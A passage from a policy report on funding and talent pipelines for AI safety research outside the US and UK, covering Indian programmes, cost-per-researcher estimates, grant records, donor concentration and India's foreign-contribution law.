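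Indian students have also organised for themselves. AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023) advertised weekly reading groups, guest lectures and career advice, open to every student at IIT Delhi. A similar group in the United States suggests what a single campus can do. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 15 members went into AI safety roles in one academic year, though the figure is self-reported and the retrospective calls the year an outlier. Georgia Tech is in Atlanta, far from Berkeley, and its students have no obvious advantage in ability over those at IIT Delhi. However, those who are US citizens have the right to work in the United States, and Georgia Tech students are much closer to people who can recommend them.

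### Olympiad contestants with equal scores

None of these programmes can show that Indians who would have made good safety researchers are doing something else. The strongest evidence of such a loss comes from mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, including those who won nothing. Agarwal also worked on the study of medallists who emigrated, but this one compares how much mathematics equally able teenagers from poor and rich countries go on to produce.

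The Olympiad suits this question because all contestants in a given year face the same six problems, for a maximum of 42 points, so their scores can be compared across countries. The scores also predict later careers. Each extra point is associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and with 2.6% more publications.

Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants to databases of doctorates and mathematical publications up to 2015. They compared people who had the same score in the same year but came from countries in different World Bank income groups. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in publications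 was 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income countries.

These percentages are regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large gaps a little. The exact equivalent of 34% is about 29%, and that of 56% is about 43%. There is no separate estimate for India, which the World Bank put in the low-income group at the time.

Emigration doesn't explain the gap. The databases include a contestant's papers wherever they later worked, so an Indian who became a professor at Princeton raises the average for low-income countries. If moving makes mathematicians more productive, the gap would have been wider had they all stayed at home.

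There are less troubling explanations. Teenagers in poor countries might enter the Olympiad to win a university place, without wanting to become mathematicians. They might also train harder for it, so that an equal score would reflect lower ability, although rich countries have better training camps. Or they might choose careers that pay more. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the jobs of the 2,272 medallists and found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved disproportionately into other academic subjects or visible posts in industry. But they accept that they cannot rule out this last explanation, because someone can have an excellent job and no online profile.

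If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, the whole group's output would have been about 10% higher, and its citations 17% higher. Agarwal and Gaule regard their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of coming from a poor country, because anyone who reaches the Olympiad has already found a teacher and a national team. High-income countries have around 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, so most of the people whose talent was missed were probably never on a team.

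Some loss of the same kind is likely in AI safety, though its size could be quite different. Talent in India should be easier to find than it was in 1990, because a programmer can learn the basics of safety research online and enter a weekend competition, whereas a mathematician normally needs a doctorate. But there are far fewer posts for safety researchers than for mathematicians, who can teach at almost any university. Indian software companies also offer able graduates good salaries without requiring them to leave home, so many would choose that career even if a safety institute opened nearby.

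### The cost of one additional researcher

Even if India has plenty of missed talent, a donor needs to know what it costs to reach it. A simple formula is:

cost per additional researcher = programme cost ÷ (participants × share who stay in the field × share who would not have entered anyway)

The last share is the counterfactual effect, which is what the programme changes compared with what would have happened without it. If all of a programme's graduates become safety researchers but would have done so anyway, its counterfactual effect is zero.

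In AI Safety India's proposal, Raj aimed for at least 100 participants and gave three possible budgets. The minimum was $6,710, with every organiser and teacher working unpaid, and nearly half of it would go on subscriptions to two competing video-call services. His preferred budget of $34,210 included $25,000 in pay. An ambitious version doubled the pay and came to $61,710.

The two shares have to be assumptions. For the share who stay, 4% is a fair starting point, because Condor Camp reported that 4% of its Brazilian alumni had positions in AI safety, though an online course could easily do worse than a residential camp. At that rate, four people out of 100 would stay in the field. Most would need further training, so the last column adds a three-month fellowship for each of the four, at the Cape Town programme's cost of about $20,500. The table rounds to the nearest $100.

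| Share who would not have entered anyway (assumed) | Unpaid staff, $6,710 | Paid staff, $34,210 | Paid staff and four fellowships, $116,210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,900 | $9,500 | $32,300 |
| 50% | $3,400 | $17,100 | $58,100 |
| 25% | $6,700 | $34,200 | $116,200 |
| 10% | $16,800 | $85,500 | $290,500 |

The cost rises ninefold between the top and bottom rows, although the course, the participants and the number of graduates in the field are the same. In every row, an organiser could truthfully report that "four of our alumni work in AI safety". The share who stay matters just as much. If 1% stayed instead of 4%, every figure in the two middle columns would be four times higher.

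For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent $1,889,027 over two years on the 2022 cohort of its Century Fellowship, for people early in their careers. Its page lists eight fellows, but another organisation paid for one of them, who was working on talent search in India and China. That leaves about $270,000 for each of the other seven. This is the lowest possible cost per additional person, because it assumes that all seven stayed in the field and that none would have entered it otherwise. The comparison is a little unfair, since the money also bought two years of their work, but it shows why a donor might accept a high failure rate in a cheap Indian course.

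Selective programmes place a larger share of their participants in the field, but a smaller share of those people needed the programme to get there. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier fellows work in the field, but it takes people who are nearly ready for a job. If only 5% of those now in the field would not have entered without MATS, the programme adds four researchers for every 100 participants. An open course that places only 4% would add 3.6 if 90% of those would not otherwise have entered, which is plausible when most graduates had never heard of AI safety. A placement rate twenty times as high therefore need not mean many more additional researchers. The 5% is invented for this example and may be much too low.

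The online course from Hyderabad and Madras is an extreme case. If just one of its 11,880 students became a safety researcher because of it, Open Philanthropy would have spent $7,000 to gain that researcher. The full cost was higher, because universities paid the three professors and NPTEL ran the platform. But with that many students, the course could be good value even if almost all of them took nothing lasting from it.

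The formula counts each person as either additional or not, but a programme may simply bring someone into the field sooner. If an Indian engineer would have found AI safety two years later and then worked on it for 20 years, the course has gained a tenth of a researcher. Someone who expects advanced AI soon would value those two years more. The formula also leaves out mentors' time, which the budgets above barely cover. An experienced researcher who mentors a beginner in Agartala has less time for other people.

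### Data that would settle the question

The best test would copy the Olympiad study. Several large programmes could give applicants from every country the same research task, mark it without knowing where they live, and find out five years later what all of them were doing, including those they rejected. If Indians were less likely to be working on AI safety than Americans who had equal marks and had wanted to just as much, talent was being missed. If the two groups were working in the field at similar rates, the present system would be finding Indians about as well as it finds Americans, wherever they end up living.

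Programmes already have many of the records needed to check whether talent is being missed. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship* report 2,361 applicants across 11 runs of AI safety courses, but do not break the figure down by country. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that about one applicant in 100 got into the Cape Town fellowship. AI Safety South Africa, which ran that fellowship, could therefore follow up hundreds of people who wanted to do this research and did not get a place.

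That would show whether talent is lost but not whether a programme recovers it. To test the programme, organisers could draw lots among applicants of similar quality and compare those who got a place with those who didn't. Agarwal and Gaule have since done this in mathematics. Their *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* describes a trial that randomly selected which of 620 gifted students from 44 countries would take an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics. A fellowship with ten places would have to pool several years of results to make a useful comparison. An online course could do so in one round if it had twice as many good applicants as places.

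Researchers would also need to ask people who left the pipeline why they left, because the remedies differ. Someone who could not get a visa might need an employer in India, someone who could not afford three unpaid months needs a stipend, and neither would help someone who lost interest. The cheapest first step would be to send a short survey to the 5,114 people who registered for the exam in 2024, asking whether they had looked for work in AI safety and what had stopped them. If only a few dozen had looked, India's main shortage would be of people interested in the field. If a thousand had looked and hardly any had found a place, it would be much harder to argue that the best people always find their own way in.

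## How much money reaches other regions, and what limits it

An engineer in Hyderabad who wants to do AI safety research without emigrating would most likely be funded by an American foundation. Nobody seems to have published a total for what these foundations spend on such work outside the United States and United Kingdom, but the individual grants on record are mostly small.

A funding gap is the difference between the money that worthwhile projects in a place could use and the money they get. A country with only two good projects has low spending but no funding gap if both have enough money.

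### Ways of counting

A grant might count as Indian because the recipient has a registered address in India, the work takes place there, or the researcher comes from there. An air-quality project unrelated to AI shows how much the choice of definition matters. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended funding for three partners who were installing low-cost sensors in South Asia: $700,000 for the University of California, Berkeley (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Air Quality Sensors in South Asia*); $228,000 for IIT Delhi (Open Philanthropy, *Indian Institute of Technology Delhi — Air Quality Sensors in South Asia*); and two grants totalling $900,000 for the Council on Energy, Environment, and Water, an Indian research institute (Open Philanthropy, *Council on Energy, Environment, and Water — Air Quality Sensors in South Asia*).

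India received 62% of this $1.83 million, counting by recipients' registered addresses. The share is higher when counting by where the work was done, because the sensors are in South Asia, although the Berkeley team presumably did some of its analysis in California.

Counting by the researcher's home country would change the AI safety figures most. About half of MATS fellows are international, so much of the money spent housing and training fellows in Berkeley would count as spending on other countries. Counting by address causes a different problem for grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Cecil Abungu to organise a research fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa, and this method would assign the money to wherever Abungu lived at the time.

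Latin America's share is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records $110,000 for policy research and science diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America. The Observatorio is based in Spain, so a count by grantee address would assign none of this money to Latin America, although an unknown part of it pays for work there. Grants to intermediaries are even harder to assign to a region. Open Philanthropy reports that the Kairos Project received $886,285 to advise and train AI safety groups, some of which may be outside the United States and Britain.

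The best way to count funding by region depends on what a donor wants. A donor who wants to keep research in the existing centres but open them to everyone should count by the researcher's home country. For a donor who wants to support local institutions, the recipient's registered address matters more, because a local organisation with money can hire people and keep them. A donor who puts local priorities first can start with where the work is done, but would also need to know who chose the research questions, which grant records rarely show.

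### The grants on record

The table compares grants for work elsewhere with grants for programmes in the United States and Britain. Some paid for very little, such as Open Philanthropy's *Gradient Institute Australian AI Safety Forum*, which funded a single event. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* and *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* cover whole summer programmes. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy recommended every grant listed. These grants are examples from the donors' own pages, not a complete count.

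| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | $294,000 | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, English-speaking Africa | Open Philanthropy |
| Trajectory Labs | $250,087 | Office space and events, Toronto | Open Philanthropy |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | AI policy, European Union and Latin America | Open Philanthropy |
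| AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | Six-month research scholarships, Buenos Aires | Good Ventures |
| AI Safety Hungary | $22,450 | Seminars and career advice | Open Philanthropy |
| Gradient Institute | $20,000 | 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum | Open Philanthropy |
| IIIT Hyderabad | $7,000 | Course on responsible and safe AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Existential Risks Alliance | $1,015,101 | Summer fellowship, Cambridge, England | Good Ventures |
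| Meridian | $957,080 | Shared workspace and programmes over three years, Cambridge, England | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $350,000 | Summer fellowship, United States | Good Ventures |

The seven grants for work elsewhere total about $781,000, less than a single grant to the summer fellowship in Cambridge, England. The fellowship and Meridian, also in Cambridge, together received $1.97 million, more than the seven grants and Condor Camp's roughly $950,000 combined.

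The difference between these sums is larger than the difference in how much work they buy. The Argentine grant would employ a senior organiser for two years at the salary BAISH quotes. If it paid only for the first six scholars, who had six months each, it would come to about $12,800 per scholar. The American fellowship has up to 15 fellows, so it costs at least $23,300 per fellow for a single summer.

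The Brazilian researcher who mapped safety work in Latin America estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent about $800,000 on building safety capacity there, across a handful of grants. That is probably too low. Condor Camp's two grants alone exceed it, even after subtracting the $61,000 spent on its South African camp, and the Argentine scholarships add $77,000. Even twice the estimate would be a very small part of the foundation's AI budget.

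Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million over three years for IIT Kanpur to monitor air quality in rural India with roughly 1,600 sensors. That is over 350 times its grant for the Hyderabad course. The foundation lists 28 grants and more than $19 million for its South Asian air-quality programme, which has its own staff. So it can find Indian institutions, vet them and send them large sums when it employs people to do so.

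Air pollution in Bihar is easier to fund than AI safety research, though, because researchers have to measure it there and India already has professors who study it. The $7,000 for Hyderabad is also poor evidence of neglect, because the foundation was looking for people to develop university courses, which don't need much money.

Other funders have supported work in Africa. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the Cape Town fellowship, but AI Safety South Africa needed about $184,500 more to fill its nine remaining places and in the end filled four. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which pays for research in poorer countries, might fund groups whose work also serves development. The University of Cape Town's safety hub already has Canadian public money.

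Applicants from any country can approach some of the larger donors directly. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* describes a Coefficient Giving call that accepts individuals and part-time projects year-round, with most decisions expected within three months. AI Safety Hungary got its grant through a call for capacity-building work. Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance was also open worldwide, until January 2026, though *Request for Proposals* warns that charities outside the United States may face extra checks. Grants under that call were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, so a group that needed $77,000 would have had to request an unusually small grant or propose a larger project than it had planned.

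### Scarce proposals or overlooked ones

Few strong proposals may come from other regions, or funders may fail to recognise the good ones they receive. If good proposals are scarce, the funding gap is small and extra money would mostly pay for weak work. But the gap could be large, without anyone at the foundations noticing, if funders are overlooking good proposals.

| Evidence | If strong proposals are scarce | If funders overlook strong proposals |
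|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | Proposals of equal quality succeed equally often, wherever they come from | Proposals from unfamiliar places succeed less often than equally good ones from Berkeley |
| Referees | A famous referee adds little once evaluators have read the applicant's work | A famous referee makes a large difference, even for the same work |
| Later results | Rejected projects seldom succeed with other money | Several rejected projects succeed, and those that barely won a grant do unusually well |

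A low overall acceptance rate fits either explanation. India's call for work on safe and trusted AI accepted about 1% of proposals. A committee set up for that programme chose them, according to Press Information Bureau (2025), so the low rate can't be due to a foreign funder's ignorance of India. The programme may have had money for only five projects.

The later results of funded projects are also hard to interpret. If projects in Nairobi do better on average than projects in London, funders might be demanding more from Nairobi applicants, or one brilliant team that any funder would have backed might be raising Nairobi's average. The fair comparison is between the projects that only just won a grant in each city, since their results show the standard funders set there.

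Some evidence suggests that strong proposals are scarce. The students and volunteers who do most of Latin America's safety research rarely have time to write a proposal for a three-year laboratory, and few people there have the experience to run one. A funder may be right that a promising student group isn't ready for a million dollars.

Some capable people may never apply because they expect a rejection. Their absence makes proposals look scarce even where ability isn't.

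Funders may also overlook good work because of how they judge applicants. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes a list of questions for evaluators, including "What do their references look like?" and how strongly past colleagues endorse the applicant. These questions are sensible, but an evaluator in San Francisco learns more from the praise of someone she has worked with than from that of a lecturer in Kampala she has never heard of. A critic of AI governance funding adds that the major donors judge most applications without formal criteria. The critic showed a draft to the five largest institutional donors, and none of their corrections changed that point. Without written scores, a funder can't easily check whether it treats equally good applicants alike.

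Results from outside the usual networks, such as Bogotá's in its weekend competition, are encouraging but limited. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, the ILINA Program says it has helped Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. It wanted to pay its fellows $12,000 each and was $79,950 short of its goal. A better-known programme with the record it describes would probably have raised that money easily.

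### The shortage of evaluators

Funders might recognise a good proposal but lack the time to investigate it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the post says, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

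Spending $30 million in a year through grants of $77,000 would take 390 grants, more than one a day. Much of the work of checking a team's plans and references is the same for a small grant as for a large one. Evaluators who are short of time will therefore prefer large grants, but new groups in poorer countries usually need small ones.

According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025. The average was about $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, and $26,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund. A grant the size of the Argentine one is ordinary on Manifund but tiny for Coefficient Giving, the richest donor.

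A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but had regularly seen plausible proposals wait too long or get rejected because no one had time to examine them properly.

A commenter on the recruitment post doubted that evaluators were so scarce, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that either this method works and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or it does harm and the fund should stop using it.

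The post's author replied that some good groups have funding gaps because they want money from other donors, some because they could use more money well but not well enough to beat the alternatives, and others because they are waiting for staff to review them. The foundation knows the five organisations well and has funded almost all of them. If groups like these have to wait for review, an unknown group in Lagos probably waits longer or gets a quick refusal.

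Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage partly by closing its open call for AI governance projects so that staff could identify missing organisations and recruit people to found them. This may produce better projects, but it favours people the staff have already heard of, whereas strangers could answer the open call. Another commenter pointed out that the post's four examples of early-career evaluators had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Such evaluators may be excellent judges of research but are unlikely to know many people in places such as Hyderabad.

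Hiring evaluators who live in a region or know it well would address the shortages of both time and contacts. The South Asian air-quality programme shows that dedicated staff can direct large sums to one region. A cheaper method is re-granting, in which a donor gives a lump sum to an organisation with local knowledge and lets it make small grants. However, India's law on foreign donations, the FCRA, restricts re-granting.

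No major AI safety funder appears to publish applications and rejections by country, and comparing the explanations would require at least that data. The *AI safety funder bulletin* doesn't divide grants by region. Longterm Wiki's *Gradient Institute — Australian AI Safety Forum* is one entry in an outside database of more than 2,600 Coefficient Giving grants, so anyone could classify those grants by country, though this would take time. The result would show spending by country but not which applicants were rejected.

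Manifund is the best place to test whether donors overlook good work in other regions, because it makes its proposals public. A researcher could take proposals from many countries, remove the names and places, and ask experienced evaluators to score them. If unfunded proposals from Nairobi scored as well as funded ones from London, donors were overlooking good work. The sums on Manifund are small, and some applicants go there only after larger donors have refused them, but this would still be a much better test than anything available now.

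### Larger budgets in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Much of the increase has gone into very large grants. The foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. None of the grantees the foundation highlights is building the field in a low- or middle-income country.

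Decisions are also faster. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, the foundation approved an initial $10 million for him to found an institute. Evaluators anywhere can recognise a Fields Medal, but they need more time to judge a good engineer in Bogotá with no famous colleagues, and the foundation still calls staff time the main limit on its work. A typical grant now needs only one active approval besides the investigator's. That could help an unusual applicant whom one evaluator knows well, but it also leaves fewer people to notice if an evaluator keeps funding the same circle of people.

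The foundation argues for hurrying because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more than money in two years. This applies to other regions as well. A group in Nairobi that can't pay anyone until 2028 won't be ready to use a large donation then. But the foundation is also encouraging its strongest grantees to offer higher salaries, which may draw experienced people away from groups like BAISH.

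New founders may come from much the same places as existing ones. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start ambitious safety organisations. The project is open generally, but the foundation thinks many of the best candidates work at the leading AI companies.

Through one new call, Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on research, policy and field-building about how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Even $10 million would be almost 13 times the total of the seven smaller grants in the table. The call suits people who want to start from local priorities better than people who want laboratories for work on loss of control. However, the money may not go to institutions in poorer countries. Arizona State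 University advertised the call, and if an American university wins a grant to study Kenya, its grant will count as American funding in a tally by address.

Some newer funds may be more useful to small groups. BlueDot Impact started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year with shorter applications and about $20 million in total. These sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's but large compared with what most groups outside the two centres have received so far.

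### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy will probably fall as other donors expand. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and leaving out two small funds, its share was about 74% in 2025 and is about 56% of what donors expect to give in 2026. These shares are rough because many of the underlying numbers are guesses and some money may be counted twice.

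New donors don't always mean new places to apply. The OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, together expect to give $350 million in 2026, but the bulletin lists neither as accepting open applications. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Having other donors protects Coefficient Giving if Moskovitz and Tuna lose money, but it helps applicants less, because the same evaluators may advise several donors and one unfavourable opinion could count against a project with all of them.

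The Brazilian mapmaker thinks a field with one or two sources of money could collapse after a single shock, as the loss of FTX's money showed. Another bankruptcy like FTX's looks unlikely. Moskovitz has about $11 billion, and the foundation he shares with his wife has about $10 billion more, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The couple want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can.

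A more realistic danger is that the foundation changes its priorities. If it decides that advanced AI is two years away, it may sensibly stop paying for student programmes in Buenos Aires and fund Redwood Research instead. Students in Berkeley would lose such programmes too, but they would have other employers nearby.

Money from a single foreign source also raises doubts about independence. In Latin America, institutions are wary of American donors, which makes it harder to find a university willing to host a laboratory. Donors can fairly tell a small group with no other offers that the alternative is often no laboratory, but that won't reassure a university that values its reputation. A university would have more reason to trust a grant that gave its own researchers the right to choose their research questions and publish their findings.

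Another doubt concerns the funders' financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Tuna told Forbes that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They won't profit personally from the shares, but the charity will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

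The next large donors may have closer ties to AI companies than Moskovitz does. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied the next wave of money to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety or to groups outside the United States.

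Personal contacts may again decide who benefits. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. People who need a visa to attend such events will find it harder to meet the new donors. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its reporting on this funding is not fully independent.

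Donations from Anthropic's staff would make a group in Nairobi or Bogotá less reliant on Moskovitz and Tuna, but would also make it harder for the group to persuade a sceptical government that its tests of Anthropic's models were independent. Safety groups in Berkeley face the same difficulty. A group could reduce it by refusing donations from the staff of companies whose models it tests, or by capping the share of its budget that comes from any one company's staff. Few groups outside the two centres have enough donors to afford either rule.

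## Legal obstacles to sending grants abroad

A grant from an American foundation to a small laboratory in Hyderabad may take months to arrive, or the law may forbid it. American tax law limits what foundations can send abroad, and Indian law sets much stricter limits on what groups can accept. The Indian government tightened its limits in June 2026.

### American rules for donors

Good Ventures is a private foundation, the American legal category for a charity funded by one family or company rather than the general public. Under section 4945 of the US tax code, a private foundation owes a 20% tax on most grants to foreign organisations unless it follows one of two procedures.

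One option is an equivalency determination, in which the foundation establishes, usually with written advice from a tax lawyer, that the foreign group would qualify as a public charity if it were American. The lawyer needs the group's governing documents and normally its accounts, which should show support from a range of donors. A new group funded entirely by one foundation may fail on that point.

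The other procedure, expenditure responsibility, does not require the recipient to resemble a charity. The foundation investigates the recipient, signs an agreement on how the recipient may spend the money, collects regular reports and tells the tax authorities about the grant each year until the money is spent.

Both procedures are routine for a large foundation, but much of the work is the same whatever the size of the grant. If that work costs $5,000 in fees and staff time (an assumed figure), it adds less than 2% to a $300,000 grant, 6% to a $77,000 grant like the Argentine scholarships, and 71% to a $7,000 grant like the Hyderabad course. A state university that counts as part of a foreign government usually needs neither procedure, so a donor with little money to give has a reason to prefer such a university to a student group.

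### Registration and prior permission in India

Section 11 of India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA) bars anyone with "a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme" from accepting a foreign contribution without registering with the central government (Tilak Marg, *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010*). A group that can't register yet may apply for prior permission to receive a particular grant.

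Registration lasts five years and allows a group to take money from many donors. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *FCRA Notification Tightens Prior Permission Regime* (2025), a group must have existed for three years and spent ₹1.5 million (roughly $17,000) on its core work in that time to qualify. A student group that started in 2025 could therefore register in 2028 at the earliest.

Prior permission applies only to one project and to a specified donor, amount and purpose. Since April 2025, a group has had three years from approval to receive the money and four years to spend it. If a second foundation wants to support the same project, the group has to apply again.

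Parliament made both routes harder to use in 2020. The Council on Foundations' guide for American donors, *2026 Amendments to India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA)* (2026), lists the 2020 requirements that still apply. A group must receive foreign money through an account at one State Bank of India branch in New Delhi. It can't pass any of the money to another organisation, and it can generally spend no more than 20% of a year's foreign contributions on administration.

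The ban on re-granting probably does the most damage to AI safety groups. A large donor can't give an Indian charity $500,000 to distribute among ten student groups. Each group needs its own registration or permission. The charity could lawfully hire the students itself, but it would then have to manage them as employees.

The cap on administration used to be 50%, according to a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and seven other rights groups (2026). Administrative costs include rent, accounting and the pay of people who run the organisation. A senior organiser at the salary BAISH quotes would cost $36,000 a year. Unless the ministry accepted part of that salary as research spending, a group would need $180,000 a year in foreign grants to stay within the current 20% cap, and the salary would use up the whole administrative allowance, leaving none for rent.

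### The Rules of June 2026

The Indian Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) took effect on 22 June. Organisations must now choose their purposes from a list of 105 activities and name the states or territories where they work. Those already registered have until 21 June 2027 to declare both, and they need the ministry's approval for later changes. The fee for each extra purpose or state is ₹300, less than $4, so the main burden is the paperwork and delay.

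A registered organisation must also have spent at least ₹1 million (roughly $11,000) of foreign money over the last two financial years, or it risks losing its registration. A group whose only foreign income was a grant the size of the Hyderabad one would fall short, even if Indian donations kept it active.

When a group receives money through a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants) or another intermediary, its annual return must now give the ultimate donor's name, address and email. It is less clear whose details to give when the money came from a fund with hundreds of small donors than when it came from one rich person.

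The Rules also define a "key functionary" as a director, trustee or governing-body member, or anyone else who controls an organisation or is responsible for managing it. An organisation with foreign nationals in these roles is ordinarily ineligible for foreign money, unless they are of Indian origin or the government makes an exception. An American researcher could therefore work in a foreign-funded laboratory in Bangalore, but could not normally direct it or sit on its board.

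ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), a brief from an American group specialising in charity law, warns that this definition might cover donors that have approval rights over a project. A foundation under expenditure responsibility can't avoid the problem by giving up all oversight, because American law requires it to supervise the grant. Annual reports and a spending agreement hardly amount to control of the recipient's management, but a right to approve senior hires comes much closer.

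In *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a review for the Indian institute PRS Legislative Research, Sriram (2026) questions whether the ministry had the power to make some of these changes. The Act has five broad categories of purpose, and the Supreme Court has held that rules can't alter the scope of the law they implement. A court might strike out the list of activities on that ground, but groups applying now have to use it.

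### Whether AI safety research is on the list

The list does not mention AI, but one of its educational purposes is "Research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs." A laboratory that studies deception in language models clearly fits this description. Other entries cover science and technology education, mentoring programmes and coding courses for young people, so an introductory course on AI safety should also qualify.

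Fellowships are harder to fit under these entries. The entry for scholarships and stipends refers to "disadvantaged students", and the one for academic fellowships abroad is limited to talented students from disadvantaged backgrounds at government-recognised institutions. A research group could probably pay its fellows as junior staff under the entry for research institutions. Its case would be weaker if it advertised stipends to well-paid engineers who wanted to change careers.

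The Rules also confine the money to activities in India. An Indian group would therefore have trouble using a foreign grant to pay for a week in London like the one Axiom Futures gave the fellows in its 2024 pilot, though the donor could pay for it directly in Britain. Renting computing power from an American company is probably acceptable if the research takes place in India, but the Rules don't address this.

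Opinions differ most on policy research. Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories argue that the list effectively excludes it, along with human rights advocacy and campaigning. That seems too strong, since the list includes think-tanks. But officials have discretion, and the rights groups name the Centre for Policy Research, a prominent Delhi think-tank, among the organisations that have lost their registration. They also cite a 2020 Supreme Court judgment that confined "political nature" to active and party politics, which would help a group that only studies how to regulate AI.

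The Act already bars recipients from producing news or current affairs content. The new Rules require them to list and briefly describe each year's publications, including those by key functionaries. ICNL says groups may publish research but advises them to avoid political commentary and anything that could count as news. It also says key functionaries must disclose their own social media accounts, but the ministry's form asks for the organisation's accounts and, for key functionaries, only their publications.

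A paper on interpretability should cause no difficulty, but a newsletter on the latest AI incidents might, as might a director's newspaper article on what parliament should do about them. The restrictions therefore affect people who want to advise the Indian government more than people who want to run experiments, even though advising the government is one of the main reasons for having local institutions.

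### A $300,000 grant in three parts

Suppose an American foundation promises $300,000 to a new group in Bangalore that is too young to register. The ministry grants prior permission and splits the money into three instalments of $100,000. It will release the second and third only after the group has spent at least $75,000 of the previous instalment and officials have made a field inquiry into the spending.

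If the group spends about $8,300 a month, it will have spent $75,000 after nine months. It then applies with bank statements, a report and an accountant's certificate. The remaining $25,000 will last three more months, but the rule sets no deadline for the inquiry. The table counts months from the day of approval and assumes that the first instalment arrives that day.

| Wait for each later instalment | Second arrives | Third arrives | Total time without money | Last dollar spent |
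|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | None | Month 36 |
| 6 months | Month 15 | Month 30 | 6 months | Month 42 |
| 9 months | Month 18 | Month 36 | 12 months | Month 48 |

With a six-month wait, the researchers would twice go three months without pay, and some would presumably take other jobs. With a nine-month wait, the group would also reach both legal time limits, since it would receive the last instalment exactly three years after approval and finish spending it exactly four years after. If the wait were any longer, the group would need an extension, which the ministry grants only in exceptional cases, according to Nishith Desai Associates.

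The group can protect itself a little by buying what it needs early. If it spends $40,000 of the first instalment on computing in the first month and $5,000 a month on salaries, it will have spent $75,000 after seven months. The remaining $25,000 covers salaries for five months instead of three. Donations from within India would help more, because the FCRA doesn't apply to them.

The principle behind the 75% rule predates the 2026 Rules, which replaced similar wording from 2020. The ministry can require instalments only for grants above ₹10 million (about $115,000), so a $77,000 grant could arrive in one payment.

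### Individuals, universities, companies and contractors

The Act defines a foreign contribution as a "donation, delivery or transfer" of money, goods or securities by a foreign source, a definition Tilak Marg also reproduces. An explanation in the Act excludes fees for goods or services that a person supplies in the ordinary course of business. The table shows how this applies to people who might do AI safety research.

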